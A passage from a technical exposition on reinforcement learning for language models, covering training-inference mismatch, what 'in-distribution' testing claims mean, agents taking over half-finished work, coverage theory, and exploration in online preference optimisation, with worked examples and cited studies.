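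Staleness can also affect how good the final model is. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) found that PipelineRL was consistently better than alternating between generation and training, and that the choice affected both how fast performance improved and where it levelled off. Some lag was harmless, since limits of 4 and 8 on how far the data could fall behind worked equally well.

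Asynchronous generation can change even the mix of prompts, which the developer sets. Pardinas and colleagues trained on five kinds of task at once and found that tasks that finished quickly were overrepresented in the early batches. Function-calling problems made up 20.5 per cent of the first 2,928 completed rollouts, against a target of 10 per cent, while logic puzzles made up 5.7 per cent, against a target of 15. A sampler that favoured task types below their targets reduced the average gap from the targets to less than 0.03 percentage points by step 250. The sampler did not correct for a later filter, which drops prompts whose responses all earn the same reward and can change the mix again.

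The remaining mismatch would exist even with no lag. Developers usually generate text with one program, built for speed, and compute gradients with another. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that differences in numerical precision and in the order of arithmetic make the two programs assign different probabilities to the same token, even with identical weights. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) measures the difference by recomputing the log-probability of every sampled token in the trainer. In some positions, the two programs assign the highest probability to different tokens.

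For a token $y_t$ that follows the text $h_t$, the full correction is a product of two ratios:

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{train}}(y_t\mid h_t;\theta)}{\pi_{\text{sample}}(y_t\mid h_t;\theta_{\text{old}})} = \frac{\pi_{\text{train}}(y_t\mid h_t;\theta)}{\pi_{\text{train}}(y_t\mid h_t;\theta_{\text{old}})} \times \frac{\pi_{\text{train}}(y_t\mid h_t;\theta_{\text{old}})}{\pi_{\text{sample}}(y_t\mid h_t;\theta_{\text{old}})}$$

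The first ratio on the right measures the lag, and the second measures the software difference. According to *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the lag grows with the size of the updates during a run, while the software difference stays roughly constant. A developer who logs only the combined ratio cannot tell which one is causing trouble. The same paper describes a separate fault that reweighting cannot fix. If the system passes text to the trainer instead of token numbers, the trainer may split the text into different tokens and compute gradients for a sequence that the policy never produced. Passing the token numbers prevents this.

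Even the full product corrects only the choice of the next token. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* points out that the mismatch ratio does not correct for how often the sampler reached the text before that token. To correct for that too, a developer would have to multiply the ratios of all the earlier tokens, and small errors would add up. If the two programs' log-probabilities differ randomly by about 0.01 per token, their totals over a 10,000-token response typically differ by about 1 nat, which is a factor of 2.7 in the response's probability.

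## Stating an "in-distribution" claim that can be checked

A developer who claims to have tested a model "in distribution" after reinforcement learning could mean any of five distributions:

- the prompt distribution, meaning the tasks or starting states that the developer supplied
- the starting policy's outputs, meaning what the model produced on those prompts before training
- the final policy's outputs, meaning what the released model produces on them
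- the full log, meaning everything that the successive policies sampled during the run
- the effective data, meaning the part of the log that changed the weights

These can differ greatly. In the example about a drug's side effects, the starting policy invents citations (response C) 1 per cent of the time. Suppose the developer samples a thousand responses and makes an update that raises C's share to 14.9 per cent, then samples another thousand, makes an update that raises it to 72 per cent, and releases the model. Responses come in groups of eight, and a group affects the weights only if the rewards within it differ.

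| Distribution | Share of response C |
|---|---|
| Prompts | None (the prompt never changes) |
| Starting policy's outputs | 1% |
| Final policy's outputs | 72% |
| Full log | 8% |
| Effective data | 10% |

A reward model that works well on a random sample from this log has been tested on responses of which 8 per cent contain invented citations, compared with 72 per cent of the released model's responses.

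### Groups with equal rewards

The effective data are smaller than the log because GRPO and related methods score each response relative to its group. For a group of $G$ responses with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, mean $\bar r$ and standard deviation $\sigma_r$, the advantage of response $i$ is

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r+\varepsilon}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If all the rewards are equal, each one equals the mean, and every advantage is zero. The clipped objective described earlier multiplies each response's probability ratio by its advantage, so the whole group contributes nothing to the gradient. This happens whether all the responses pass or all of them fail.

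If each response passes with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that a group gives no signal is $p^G+(1-p)^G$. For groups of eight, the size Pardinas and colleagues used, this chance is 0.8 per cent when $p$ is 0.5, 43 per cent when $p$ is 0.9, and 92 per cent when $p$ is 0.99 or 0.01. A log can therefore contain thousands of attempts at a task even though those attempts had almost no direct effect on the weights.

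Dropping these groups also changes the mix of tasks. Suppose the prompts are split evenly between two kinds of task, and the model solves prompts of one kind 50 per cent of the time and prompts of the other kind 95 per cent of the time. After filtering, the easier kind makes up only about 25 per cent of the data. The task proportions given earlier for Pardinas and colleagues are from before this filter, so they apply to the full log and not to the effective data.

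A group of responses with equal rewards can still contribute a gradient if the loss includes a separate KL penalty. A length penalty can also break ties. Pardinas and colleagues subtract up to one point from responses that come close to the token limit, so eight correct answers can earn different rewards.

The responses in a useful group also do not count equally. If one response in eight passes, its advantage is about 2.65, and each failure's is about −0.38. A count of retained responses is therefore only a rough guide to what shaped the model.

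### A half-finished coding task

Suppose a developer trains a coding agent on whole tasks. Each task begins with a bug report and an untouched repository (the project's folder of code) and ends when the agent submits a fix and the tests run. After release, a user asks the agent to finish a colleague's half-done fix. The colleague has edited three files, one test still fails, and the agent has no record of how the edits came about.

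| Distribution | Is the half-finished task inside it? |
|---|---|
| Prompts | Yes, if "prompt" means the text of the bug report. No, if it includes the repository, because every training task began with an untouched one. |
| Starting policy's outputs | Perhaps, for the edited files alone. Fresh rollouts from the starting checkpoint would show whether it makes similar edits. |
| Final policy's outputs | Perhaps, for the files alone. Fresh rollouts from the released checkpoint would show this. |
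| Full log | Perhaps, for the files alone, if the developer saved copies of the repository partway through rollouts and can search them. |
| Effective data | Only if similar files appear in the log, in groups whose rewards differed. |

The agent's state includes both the files and its context. During training, the agent had made every edit in the repository itself, and its context held the commands it had used. Unless the agent software trims old context, every policy in the run had zero probability of reaching a state with edited files but no record of the edits in context. For the full state, the answer in the last four rows is no.

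The user cannot tell from that classification whether the agent will succeed. A new bug report also leads to text that never appeared in training, and a well-trained agent handles many new bug reports. The developer's test score applies to a held-out bug report because it comes from the same procedure as the training reports. The colleague's edits come from a different procedure, so the user cannot assume the score applies to them without a test.

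### The case for the ordinary usage

Developers have a good argument for calling a test on held-out prompts "in distribution", because they choose the prompts and the policy cannot change the pool. On-policy training also uses the states that the policy itself reaches, so the released model has usually been trained on the kinds of situation that its own actions produce.

The argument is even stronger when the developer draws fresh rollouts from the released model. The fraction that succeed estimates the model's success rate on that pool of prompts, with the same margin of error as for a spam filter, whatever happened during training. If users send prompts from the same pool and run the model with the same settings and tools, the developer can apply the estimate to them without knowing anything about the training states.

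Pardinas and colleagues held out a random 10 per cent of each training source as validation data before reinforcement learning and never trained on it. They also used this data to choose the task mixture and the best checkpoint, which tends to make the chosen checkpoint's validation score slightly too high. Their main results come from separate benchmarks.

The usage is wrong when developers apply it to states that other people or systems create, or when they treat the log as a record of the released model. The final weights generated none of the training data. This matters little if the last update was small, but developers often release an earlier checkpoint. Pardinas and colleagues chose the checkpoint at step 250, after about 683,000 rollouts, but the run's log continues to step 331 and about 952,000 rollouts. About 28 per cent of the logged rollouts therefore came after the chosen checkpoint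 and played no part in training it.

Sampling settings can also move a model away from its training states. Lowering the temperature makes likely outputs even more likely. If we treat each response in the drug example as a single action, the final policy invents citations 72 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88 per cent of the time at 0.6. Pardinas and colleagues changed the token limit, training with 16,000 output tokens and testing with 32,000, so any part of a response past 16,000 tokens was longer than anything the model produced in the run. The model still did well, which they credit to the base model's existing ability to handle long texts.

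Users and tools bring in other states. A user may change the requirements halfway through, or a search tool may return pages that did not exist during training. Experiments in which a model learns from another agent's data, or continues from states that agent reached, give some idea of how much this can matter.

### Learning from another agent's experience

In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) asked whether two learners would learn the same thing from the same data. They adapted their design from a 1963 psychology experiment in which two young animals received the same visual input but only one controlled its own movement.

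They trained pairs of game-playing agents. The active agent learned in the usual way, from its own play. The passive agent had the same architecture but different initial weights, and it learned from the same batches in the same order without choosing any actions during training. Both used Double DQN, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action and usually picks the highest. Across 57 Atari games, the passive agents generally failed to learn adequately from data that were good enough for the active ones. After 100 million steps, the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75 per cent of the states that the active agent visited.

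Different initial weights do not fully explain the gap. In another version, the researchers trained one agent, copied it, and froze the original. The copy then trained on data from the frozen agent's play. Because the two began with identical weights, the copy's own starting policy had generated that data. Its performance still fell quickly in all but the easiest games.

Ostrovski and colleagues attribute the gap to limited data combined with a neural network that generalises too freely. The frozen agent rarely tried actions it estimated to be poor, so the data did little to correct the copy when it overestimated them. A small error could then change which action the copy ranked highest and take it into unfamiliar states. When 10 to 20 per cent of each batch came from the copy's own experience, the gap shrank substantially, and at 50 per cent it disappeared.

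This result supports the view that on-policy data are valuable. It also shows that knowing what data a model was trained on is weak evidence about its behaviour, because two agents trained on identical batches can behave very differently. The size of the effect may not carry over to language models, since the result comes from value-based agents playing Atari games and language models often learn well from fixed demonstrations.

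### Taking over from a stranger

In *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023) took agents that had trained on their own experience and tested them from unusual starting states. They trained 160 agents to control four simulated robots, ten for each combination of robot and algorithm. Each agent produced 200 runs, of which they kept the 100 with the highest rewards. They picked five states from the middle of each run they kept and had other agents take over from there. An agent failed if the simulator ended the run, typically because the robot had fallen over.

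The agents that produced the starting states could nearly always continue from them, so the states were recoverable. The table gives average failure rates for agents continuing from their own states and from states produced by agents trained with the same algorithm but a different random seed. Soft actor-critic (SAC) is an off-policy algorithm that rewards varied behaviour.

| Robot | SAC, own states | SAC, other agents' states | PPO, own states | PPO, other agents' states |
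|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 0.9% | 38.0% | 3.9% | 81.6% |
| Walker2d | 0.8% | 26.9% | 0.0% | 70.1% |
| Hopper | 0.4% | 32.6% | 0.9% | 56.5% |
| Ant | 0.6% | 2.7% | 1.0% | 3.5% |

Each humanoid agent had learned to balance in a particular posture. An agent that took over had to move the robot from the previous agent's posture into its own, and the robot often fell. Ant has four legs and is hard to topple, so unfamiliar states had little effect on performance. The robot, the environment and the task's starting conditions were the same throughout, so a developer using the ordinary definition would have called all of these agents in distribution.

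Lan and colleagues reduced the failures by starting some training runs from states in the agent's own past. They favoured states that had once led to good results but that the current agent valued poorly. For SAC on the humanoid, the failure rate from other SAC agents' states fell from 38.0 to 5.8 per cent, without hurting ordinary performance or using extra steps of experience. Choosing at random among suitable past states reduced it only to 19.7 per cent. An agent can therefore learn to cope with many of other agents' states without training on them, though it may need to practise from more starting points than the task provides.

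### Continuing an unfamiliar line of reasoning

Language models have a similar problem when they continue text that they would not have written at that point. In *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, Li and Goyal (2025) tested 15 open-weight models (1.5 to 32 billion parameters) on maths and code.

The recoverability test takes a question that the model can solve, cuts off the model's reasoning at a chosen point, inserts the opening fifth of the same model's reasoning about a different question, and lets the model continue. Each part is typical of the model's output, but the combination is not. On questions that every model had solved in all eight attempts, the average success rate after the interruption was 74.9 per cent for maths and 59.1 per cent for code.

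Ordinary test scores were a poor guide to recovery. AM-Thinking-32B had the highest average on the maths benchmarks, at 82.6 per cent, but recovered only 33.4 per cent of the time. Qwen3-1.7B, which averaged 59.9 per cent, recovered 98.4 per cent of the time. Interruptions at the start reduced recovery the most. When the researchers kept the model's opening paragraph, which usually restates the question, all but two models recovered more than 83.5 per cent of the time, so much of the failure may come from losing track of the question.

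Li and Goyal also gave models the start of a stronger model's correct solution to questions they had solved at most once in eight attempts. On the maths questions common to all the models tested, no model succeeded more than 9.2 per cent of the time. Solving a question once in eight attempts is already a 12.5 per cent success rate without help, so these results don't clearly show that the partial solutions were useful. Success rates on code were higher, reaching 47.3 per cent.

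In one controlled comparison, Li and Goyal used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, to further train models with 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters that had learned from AM-Thinking-32B's correct solutions and inherited its weakness. Recoverability improved by 15.3% to 28.9%, while benchmark scores rose by only 5.4% to 7.6%. They suggest that the models learned to recover because training included their own failed attempts, but they did not test that explanation. This is good evidence that on-policy training can help in states that its log doesn't contain. But AM-Thinking-32B had also been trained with reinforcement learning and still had the weakness, so a developer can't assume that the benefit will appear.

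### Coding agents that inherit unfinished work

Two studies from 2026 examine tasks similar to the half-finished coding task, but the partial work comes from another model, not a person. Both use SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues with tests that check each fix.

KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, interrupted a Qwen model on 75 tasks and saved the repository at 181 points, such as the first edit or the first test result. Three models then took over from each point, sometimes with only the files and sometimes with a record of the earlier work. A third of the saved repositories already passed the tests, so the successor only had to keep them passing. On the 110 that were unfinished and had no new breakages, successors with only the files solved 13.6 to 23.6 per cent, depending on the model. With the form of history that worked best for each model, they solved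 23.6 to 28.2 per cent.

Missing history had a large effect even when the model was continuing its own work. Qwen needed a median of 99 actions and tool responses to continue from its own files alone, but 41 when it also had the full record. Who had done the earlier work seemed to matter less. Another model, Devstral, needed 173 steps to continue from its own files, 175 from Qwen's and 179 from Gemma's. This comparison is rough because the three sets of interruption points were different.

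Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026), in *The Handoff Tax*, switched between a weaker and a stronger model from the same company partway through a task. The pairs were Claude Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol. The new model received the edited files with either the complete history or just a note that another agent had worked on the task. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over seven switching points. Each row includes only tasks that were still running at the switch.

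| Handover | First model alone | Second model alone | Takeover with full history | Takeover with files only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku to Opus | 60.7 | 79.2 | 69.2 | 72.4 |
| Luna to Sol | 58.7 | 83.7 | 67.5 | 79.7 |
| Opus to Haiku | 75.8 | 54.6 | 65.6 | 60.9 |
| Sol to Luna | 85.8 | 63.6 | 81.0 | 75.4 |

The stronger models did 10 and 16 percentage points worse when they inherited a weaker model's work and history than when they started from scratch. For Sol, leaving out the history removed most of that loss. The weaker models did 11 and 17 points better with a stronger model's work and history than on their own, and worse without the history. An unfamiliar state can therefore help or hurt, depending on what it contains.

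Ganz and colleagues ran each task once per condition, and their experiment cannot show whether the companies had trained these models on handovers. An agent's score on whole tasks could overstate or understate how well it would complete a user's half-finished fix.

### What to log

A developer can only make precise claims about the training data if the run leaves the right records.

| Record | What it makes possible |
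|---|---|
| Every prompt and its full starting state, with the rule for drawing it | Drawing new tests from the same pool |
| The starting checkpoint, regular checkpoints during the run and the released one | Sampling fresh outputs from any stage |
| Temperature, token and time limits, tool versions and agent software | Matching the test conditions to training |
| Each response's reward and group, and the reason if a filter dropped it | Separating the effective data from the full log |
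| The checkpoint or checkpoints that generated each response, and its age in updates when the trainer used it | Measuring how stale the data were |
| For agents, copies of the files and context partway through a sample of rollouts | Restarting from the agent's own states |

Developers are most likely to lack the last of these, because copies of whole repositories take up space. A random sample of rollouts is enough for the comparison below, though it will miss rare behaviour.

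Calculating a distance between training states and test states can't replace the behavioural test, because a distance can show that two sets of states differ without showing whether the model copes with the difference. Nie tried one such measure, maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the average features of two samples. Two of the training runs described earlier had almost identical distances from the base model, 0.01093 and 0.01092, but one kept 83 per cent of the base model's average score on unrelated tests and the other kept 95 per cent. Nie used simple word-based features, but any distance has the same limitation.

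### Which comparison to run

For the coding agent, the most useful test compares a person's half-finished work with the agent's own.

1. Collect held-out tasks that people have half finished, for example from the development history of software projects. Discard any that already pass their tests.
2. Run the released agent on the same tasks from an untouched repository, and save its files partway through. Keep only the tasks that it has not yet solved at that point.
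3. Start new runs from the untouched repository, from the agent's saved files and from the person's files. Leave out the earlier history in both half-finished conditions, so that its absence affects them equally.
4. Use the same sampling settings, token limit and tests throughout.
5. Compare the results task by task.

The difference between the two half-finished conditions estimates the effect of inheriting a person's work. Comparison with the untouched condition shows whether it would be better to discard that work and start again. The two kinds of partial work should be at a similar stage, since a person may have already done the hardest part. The number of tests that still fail is a rough way to match them.

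Suppose the developer runs 300 tasks. The agent solves 24 of them only when it starts from its own partial work and 9 only when it starts from the person's. The outcome is the same in both conditions for the rest. The success rate is then 5 percentage points lower when the agent starts from the person's work, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 1 to 9 points. Repeating each run several times would help separate a real effect from sampling randomness.

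### How to word the claim

To make an "in-distribution" claim checkable, a developer reports the checkpoint, how they drew the tasks, the starting states, the sampling settings, and the result with its margin of error. They also report any important kind of state that they left out of training or did not test.

A vague version would be: "We tested the coding agent in distribution, and it performed well." With invented figures, a checkable version might read:

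> Before training, we set aside 1,000 bug reports at random from our task pool. Starting from untouched repositories, checkpoint 400 fixed 71 per cent of them, plus or minus 3 points at 95 per cent confidence. We used the same temperature, token limit and tools as in training. No training task began with partly finished work. On 300 other tasks that people had partly finished, the agent succeeded 5 points less often than when it continued its own partial work, with a 95 per cent interval of 1 to 9 points.

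The result for whole tasks now depends on the prompt distribution and the final policy's outputs, so another team with the checkpoint and the task pool could check it by drawing a new sample. They could check the statement about training tasks with only the list of starting states, but they would need the saved repositories to check the last result.

A developer who has run only the first test can still report the 71 per cent, but should add that nobody has tested the agent on work someone else started.

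## Finding what the policy never tried

A training log also leaves out the responses that the policy could have produced but never did. The grader never scores them, so training provides no direct evidence for or against them. One of them may be the best answer to the prompt, or a dangerous one.

### The chance of missing a rare response

If the policy gives a response with probability $p$, one sample misses it with probability $1-p$, and $n$ independent samples all miss it with probability

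$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-np}$$

Suppose the example about a drug's side effects has a fourth possible response, D, which asks which other medicines the person takes and warns about a dangerous combination. D is the best of the four answers, but the starting policy gives it only once in 10,000 samples on average. If the developer samples 800 responses, the chance that none of them is D is $0.9999^{800}$, or about 92 per cent. For a 95 per cent chance of seeing D at least once, the developer needs about 30,000 samples. For any response with a small probability $p$, the same chance requires about $3/p$ samples, because $e^{-3}$ is roughly 0.05.

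The arithmetic is the same for a harmful response. If the policy tells one person in 10,000 to double the dose, a review of 800 responses will probably miss it. If a million people ask the question, about 100 of them will still get that advice.

Training may change the probability of D even if the policy never samples it. The same parameters produce every response, so rewarding B for being thorough could make D more likely, and rewarding C for sounding confident could make D less likely. Because D itself never received a reward, the developer has to measure whether it became more or less likely.

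### How training makes rare responses rarer

The entropy of a policy measures how widely it spreads its responses:

$$H(\pi) = -\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\pi(y)$$

The policy's entropy is zero if the policy always gives the same response. As training concentrates probability on a few high-scoring responses, entropy eventually falls and the other responses together become less likely.

Suppose the reward model would give D a score of 5, the highest of the four, but the policy never samples D. The table repeats the earlier rounds of training, in which the developer makes each new policy the reference for the next round. It assumes that D keeps its odds relative to A, which scores 0. The last column shows the result of perfect optimisation using D's score.

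| Rounds | Entropy (nats) | D, if never sampled | Samples for a 95% chance of seeing D | D, if its score counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.36 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 | 0.86 | 1 in 13,500 | 40,000 | 1.1% |
| 2 | 0.78 | 1 in 56,000 | 168,000 | 28% |
| 3 | 0.16 | 1 in 840,000 | 2.5 million | 80% |

By the third round, the best policy would give D four times out of five, while the policy from the actual run would almost never give it. Entropy rises in the first round because A no longer dominates, even though D becomes rarer, so a developer who monitored only entropy would see little wrong until round three.

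*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) predicts the same collapse onto a single response for REBEL, a method that fits the policy to differences in reward and resets the reference every round. In the paper's chat experiment with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, REBEL's length-adjusted win rate on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark peaked at 43.8 per cent in round three and fell to 42.9 per cent by round five. A version that subtracts the reward already absorbed in earlier rounds kept improving, to 44.1 per cent. These differences are small, and a win rate is only an indirect sign of lost variety.

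### Two definitions of coverage

To predict how much a learner will miss, theorists compare the policy that collects the data with the policy that training is trying to reach. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, use the largest ratio between the two policies' probabilities:

$$C_{\text{cov}} = \max_{x,y}\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

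Here $\pi^*$ is the best policy under the KL penalty, and a large coefficient means poor coverage. In the example with $\beta = 1$, the best policy gives D 1.1 per cent of the time, which is 109 times D's starting probability. No other response has a larger ratio, so the coefficient is 109.

A developer who knew the ratios could imitate the best policy without any training by sampling from the starting policy and keeping each response with a probability proportional to its ratio. The developer would keep one response in 109 on average.

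The KL penalty limits how bad coverage can be. If scores differ by at most $R_{\max}$, the coefficient can't exceed $e^{R_{\max}/\beta}$, which is 148 in the example. Halving $\beta$ raises that limit to about 22,000 and the actual coefficient to about 2,800.

A density ratio treats every response as unrelated to every other, and a single very rare response can determine it. Kim and colleagues use a definition based on features instead. They describe each response with a list of numbers, $\phi(x,y)$, and measure how much those numbers vary when a policy responds to the same prompt repeatedly:

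$$\mathbb{V}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\Big[\big(\phi(x,y)-\bar\phi_\pi(x)\big)\big(\phi(x,y)-\bar\phi_\pi(x)\big)^{\top}\Big]$$

where $\bar\phi_\pi(x)$ is the policy's average feature list for the prompt. The coefficient is the smallest $C$ for which $\mathbb{V}(\pi^*) \preceq C\,\mathbb{V}(\pi)$. This means that no feature, or weighted combination of features, varies more than $C$ times as much under the best policy as under the data-collecting one.

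In an example that leaves D aside, a single feature equals 1 if the answer invents citations and 0 otherwise. The starting policy invents citations 1 per cent of the time, so the feature's variance is $0.01 \times 0.99 = 0.0099$. After one round of training, the rate is 14.9 per cent and the variance is 0.127, so the coefficient is about 13. Variance matters because labellers can only learn about a feature from pairs that differ in it. About 2 per cent of the starting policy's pairs differ in this feature, compared with 25 per cent after the round of training.

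Under this second definition, a dataset can cover a response that it doesn't contain. If some ordinary answers ask about other medicines and others warn about combinations, the labels on those answers give some information about D, which does both. How much they give depends on whether the features capture what makes D good, and nobody has a list of features known to do that for a real language model.

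### How fresh samples improve coverage

Kim and colleagues use the feature definition to explain why online DPO, which collects new preference pairs from the current policy, often does better than DPO on a fixed dataset. In their version, an oracle labels the pairs, and each round trains the policy only on that round's pairs and keeps the original policy as the reference.

They assume that every policy has the form $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\propto\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{\theta\cdot\phi(x,y)}$, so that learning comes down to finding the right weights $\theta^*$. Let $r_k$ be a bound on the distance from $\theta^*$ after $k$ rounds, and let $C(r)$ be the worst coverage coefficient of any policy within distance $r$ of the target. With batches of $n$ pairs, and leaving out a logarithm, they show that

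$$r_{k+1}^2 = \frac{c}{n}\,C(r_k)$$

for some constant $c$. A better policy has better coverage, so its next batch is more informative and the next policy is better still.

A worked example uses $C(r) = e^{2r}$, a crude bound that always holds in their setting, with a starting distance of 4 and $c/n = 0.001$.

| Round | Bound on distance from target | Bound on coverage coefficient |
|---|---|---|
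| 0 | 4.00 | 2,981 |
| 1 | 1.73 | 32 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 0.038 | 1.08 |
| 4 | 0.033 | 1.07 |

A learner that took all four batches from the starting policy would still have a bound of 0.86. But if the batches were a tenth the size, the bound after the first round would be 5.5, which is worse than the starting distance, and later rounds would never guarantee an improvement. The first batch has to be larger than a threshold proportional to the starting coefficient.

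To get within $\varepsilon$ of the target, a learner limited to the first policy's samples needs at least on the order of $C/\varepsilon^2$ labelled pairs in the worst case, where $C$ is the starting coefficient. The online learner needs on the order of

$$\max\!\left(\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\; C\ln\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

where $R$ is the starting distance. People sometimes shorten this to $C\ln(1/\varepsilon)$, but that covers only the cost of poor coverage. If $C$ is 10,000, $R$ is 10 and we ignore constants, an error of 0.1 takes the fixed-data learner a million pairs and the online learner 46,000. An error of 0.01 takes 100 million and one million, because the $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ term has taken over.

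The analysis relies on strong assumptions. The fixed features must be able to express the target policy, and its responses must vary in every feature direction. The oracle must label pairs with exactly the true preference probabilities. If a language model does the labelling, the policy converges on that model's preferences instead. The constants also depend on the number of features and can be very large, so the formulas show how the number of labels needed grows but can't be used to predict how many labels a developer will need. The analysis does suggest using large batches early, when coverage is poor, and again at the end, when precision matters.

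The experimental results go in the direction the theory predicts. On a summarisation task, Kim and colleagues trained a small Pythia model for five rounds, with fresh pairs each round, and compared it with one trained for five passes over the first round's pairs. Averaged over five runs, the online version did clearly better, while the fixed-data version levelled off and got worse after its first pass.

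On general chat, the table gives length-adjusted win rates from AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 32.0% |
| Fixed-data DPO, three passes | 41.3% |
| Online DPO, one round | 39.8% |
| Online DPO, two rounds | 43.2% |
| Online DPO, three rounds | 45.4% |

In the summarisation test, the online version received five times as many labelled pairs, so the gain could come partly from more labels. Win rates also can't show whether coverage improved as the theory describes.

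### What poor starting coverage costs

Foster and colleagues prove a lower bound that seems to point the other way. They consider any learner that can obtain responses only by sampling from the starting model or from a policy it has trained. Unless the learner has the grader score a large fraction of all possible responses, the number of responses it must draw is, in the worst case, at least on the order of

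$$\min\big(C_{\text{cov}},\; e^{R_{\max}/\beta}\big)$$

with $C_{\text{cov}}$ as the density ratio. Their proof hides one good response where the starting policy rarely goes. The learner can try different parameter settings until one makes the hidden response likely, but the number of settings to try grows exponentially with the number of features. Otherwise it has to keep drawing from the starting policy until the response turns up.

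The two results are compatible because online DPO still needs a first batch about as large as the starting coefficient. Fresh sampling reduces the number of samples needed for every later improvement, whereas the lower bound is on the number needed to find anything to improve on. If the developer in the example draws 800 responses and never sees D, a second batch from the updated policy is no more likely to contain it.

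Kim and colleagues count labelled pairs, whereas Foster and colleagues bound the number of draws from the model. Even when coverage is poor, training may not need many labels. Foster and colleagues' method, SpannerSampling, draws many responses from the starting policy but collects a reward only when two responses differ in a way that earlier pairs did not. In the drug example, a developer might draw 30,000 responses, discard those that resemble responses already scored, and send a few dozen to labellers. This saves a lot of money when expert labels cost much more than samples.

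Kim and colleagues describe another way round the problem. They draw half of each batch from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution designed to vary every feature as evenly as possible. The number of pairs needed then no longer depends on the starting policy's coverage, and two rounds are enough. But to construct that distribution, the developer needs a list of the features of every possible response to every prompt, which can't exist for open-ended text. The lower bound doesn't apply to this method, because it assumes that a learner sees only what it samples.

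### Whether to explore on purpose

Online DPO explores passively, trying only what the current policy happens to produce. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can work very badly even with only two possible responses. If the starting policy rarely gives the better one, online DPO has a substantial chance of staying well short of the best policy for up to $\tfrac12 e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds. That is about 134,000 rounds for $\beta = 0.01$ and about 36 billion for $\beta = 0.005$.

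Their alternative, XPO, adds one term to the DPO loss:

$$\min_\pi\;\Big[\,\alpha\sum_i\ln\pi(\tilde y_i\mid x_i) \;+\; \text{DPO loss}\,\Big]$$

The responses $\tilde y_i$ come from the reference policy, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the bonus. The new term lowers the probability of familiar responses, which raises the probability of others because probabilities sum to one. If the bonus cut A from 90 to 50 per cent and the rest kept their relative proportions, D would become five times as common, at 1 in 2,000. Theorists call this optimism, because the policy behaves as if responses with little data might be better than they look. If they are better, the policy has found something useful, and if not, the new labels correct the mistake.

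In each pair, XPO compares a response from the current policy with one from the reference policy. Its guarantee depends on how well the best possible data-collecting distribution would cover all the candidate policies, not on how well the starting policy covers them. In the two-response case, a distribution that gives each response probability 1/2 has a coverage coefficient of at most 2, however rare the better response was under the starting policy.

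The practical evidence is weaker. Xie and colleagues ran three rounds of XPO and of ordinary iterative DPO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. XPO scored 29.4 to DPO's 27.3 on AlpacaEval 2.0, and 27.2 to 24.9 on Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark. They warn that changing the random seed alone can move win rates by 3 to 4 points, so these gains could be noise. Another team did about as well with a simpler form of exploration, training a model on the best and worst of eight sampled responses. It scored 31.7 on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 23.1 on Arena-Hard, though it used four times as many responses.

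XPO saves labels but may require a lot of computation. Its bonus makes the optimisation problem harder, and Foster and colleagues prove that no method of this type can be efficient in both labels and running time in every case. The bonus also doesn't depend on quality, so it would raise C along with D, and a reward model that scores invented citations too highly would then reinforce C.

Optimism only makes sense when the developer can collect more labels. For a fixed dataset, theorists usually recommend pessimism. *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses an optimistic bonus online and a pessimistic penalty offline, where the penalty discourages responses that the data hardly cover.

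*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) argues that no bonus is necessary. The learner fits a preference model to the data so far, then samples the first response in each pair from the best policy under that model and the KL penalty. The second response again comes from the reference policy. The total shortfall over $T$ rounds grows only with $\ln T$, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning theory, without a KL penalty, has a lower bound that grows with $\sqrt{T}$.

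The proof works because the penalty limits how much any response's probability can change. With scores between 0 and 1, the best policy for any reward function keeps every response's probability within a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$ of its starting value, so the reference policy's samples stay relevant throughout training. But the same factor multiplies the bound on the shortfall, and it rises from 2.7 when $\beta$ is 1 to about 22,000 when $\beta$ is 0.1. Greedy sampling did almost as well as optimistic methods in Wu and colleagues' small simulations, but these used six possible responses and $\beta = 1$, a setting where their theory already predicts little harm from skipping the bonus.

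The drug example shows why proofs can support both XPO and greedy sampling. Under a strong penalty, even the best policy seldom gives D, so a learner that never finds it loses almost nothing. With $\beta = 1$, the best achievable value of the penalised objective falls by only 0.011 if D is unavailable. It falls by 0.17 with $\beta = 1/2$ and by 0.53 with $\beta = 1/3$. A developer who keeps the policy close to its starting point can reasonably skip the exploration bonus, while one who hopes to find new kinds of answer has more reason to use it. In both cases, a proof of low average shortfall gives no information about a rare harmful response that nobody has sampled.

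### Whether training finds solutions the base model lacks

Researchers disagree on the same question about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the reward comes from checking the answer. Some think RLVR teaches models to solve new problems, while others think it only makes them more reliable on problems they could already solve occasionally.

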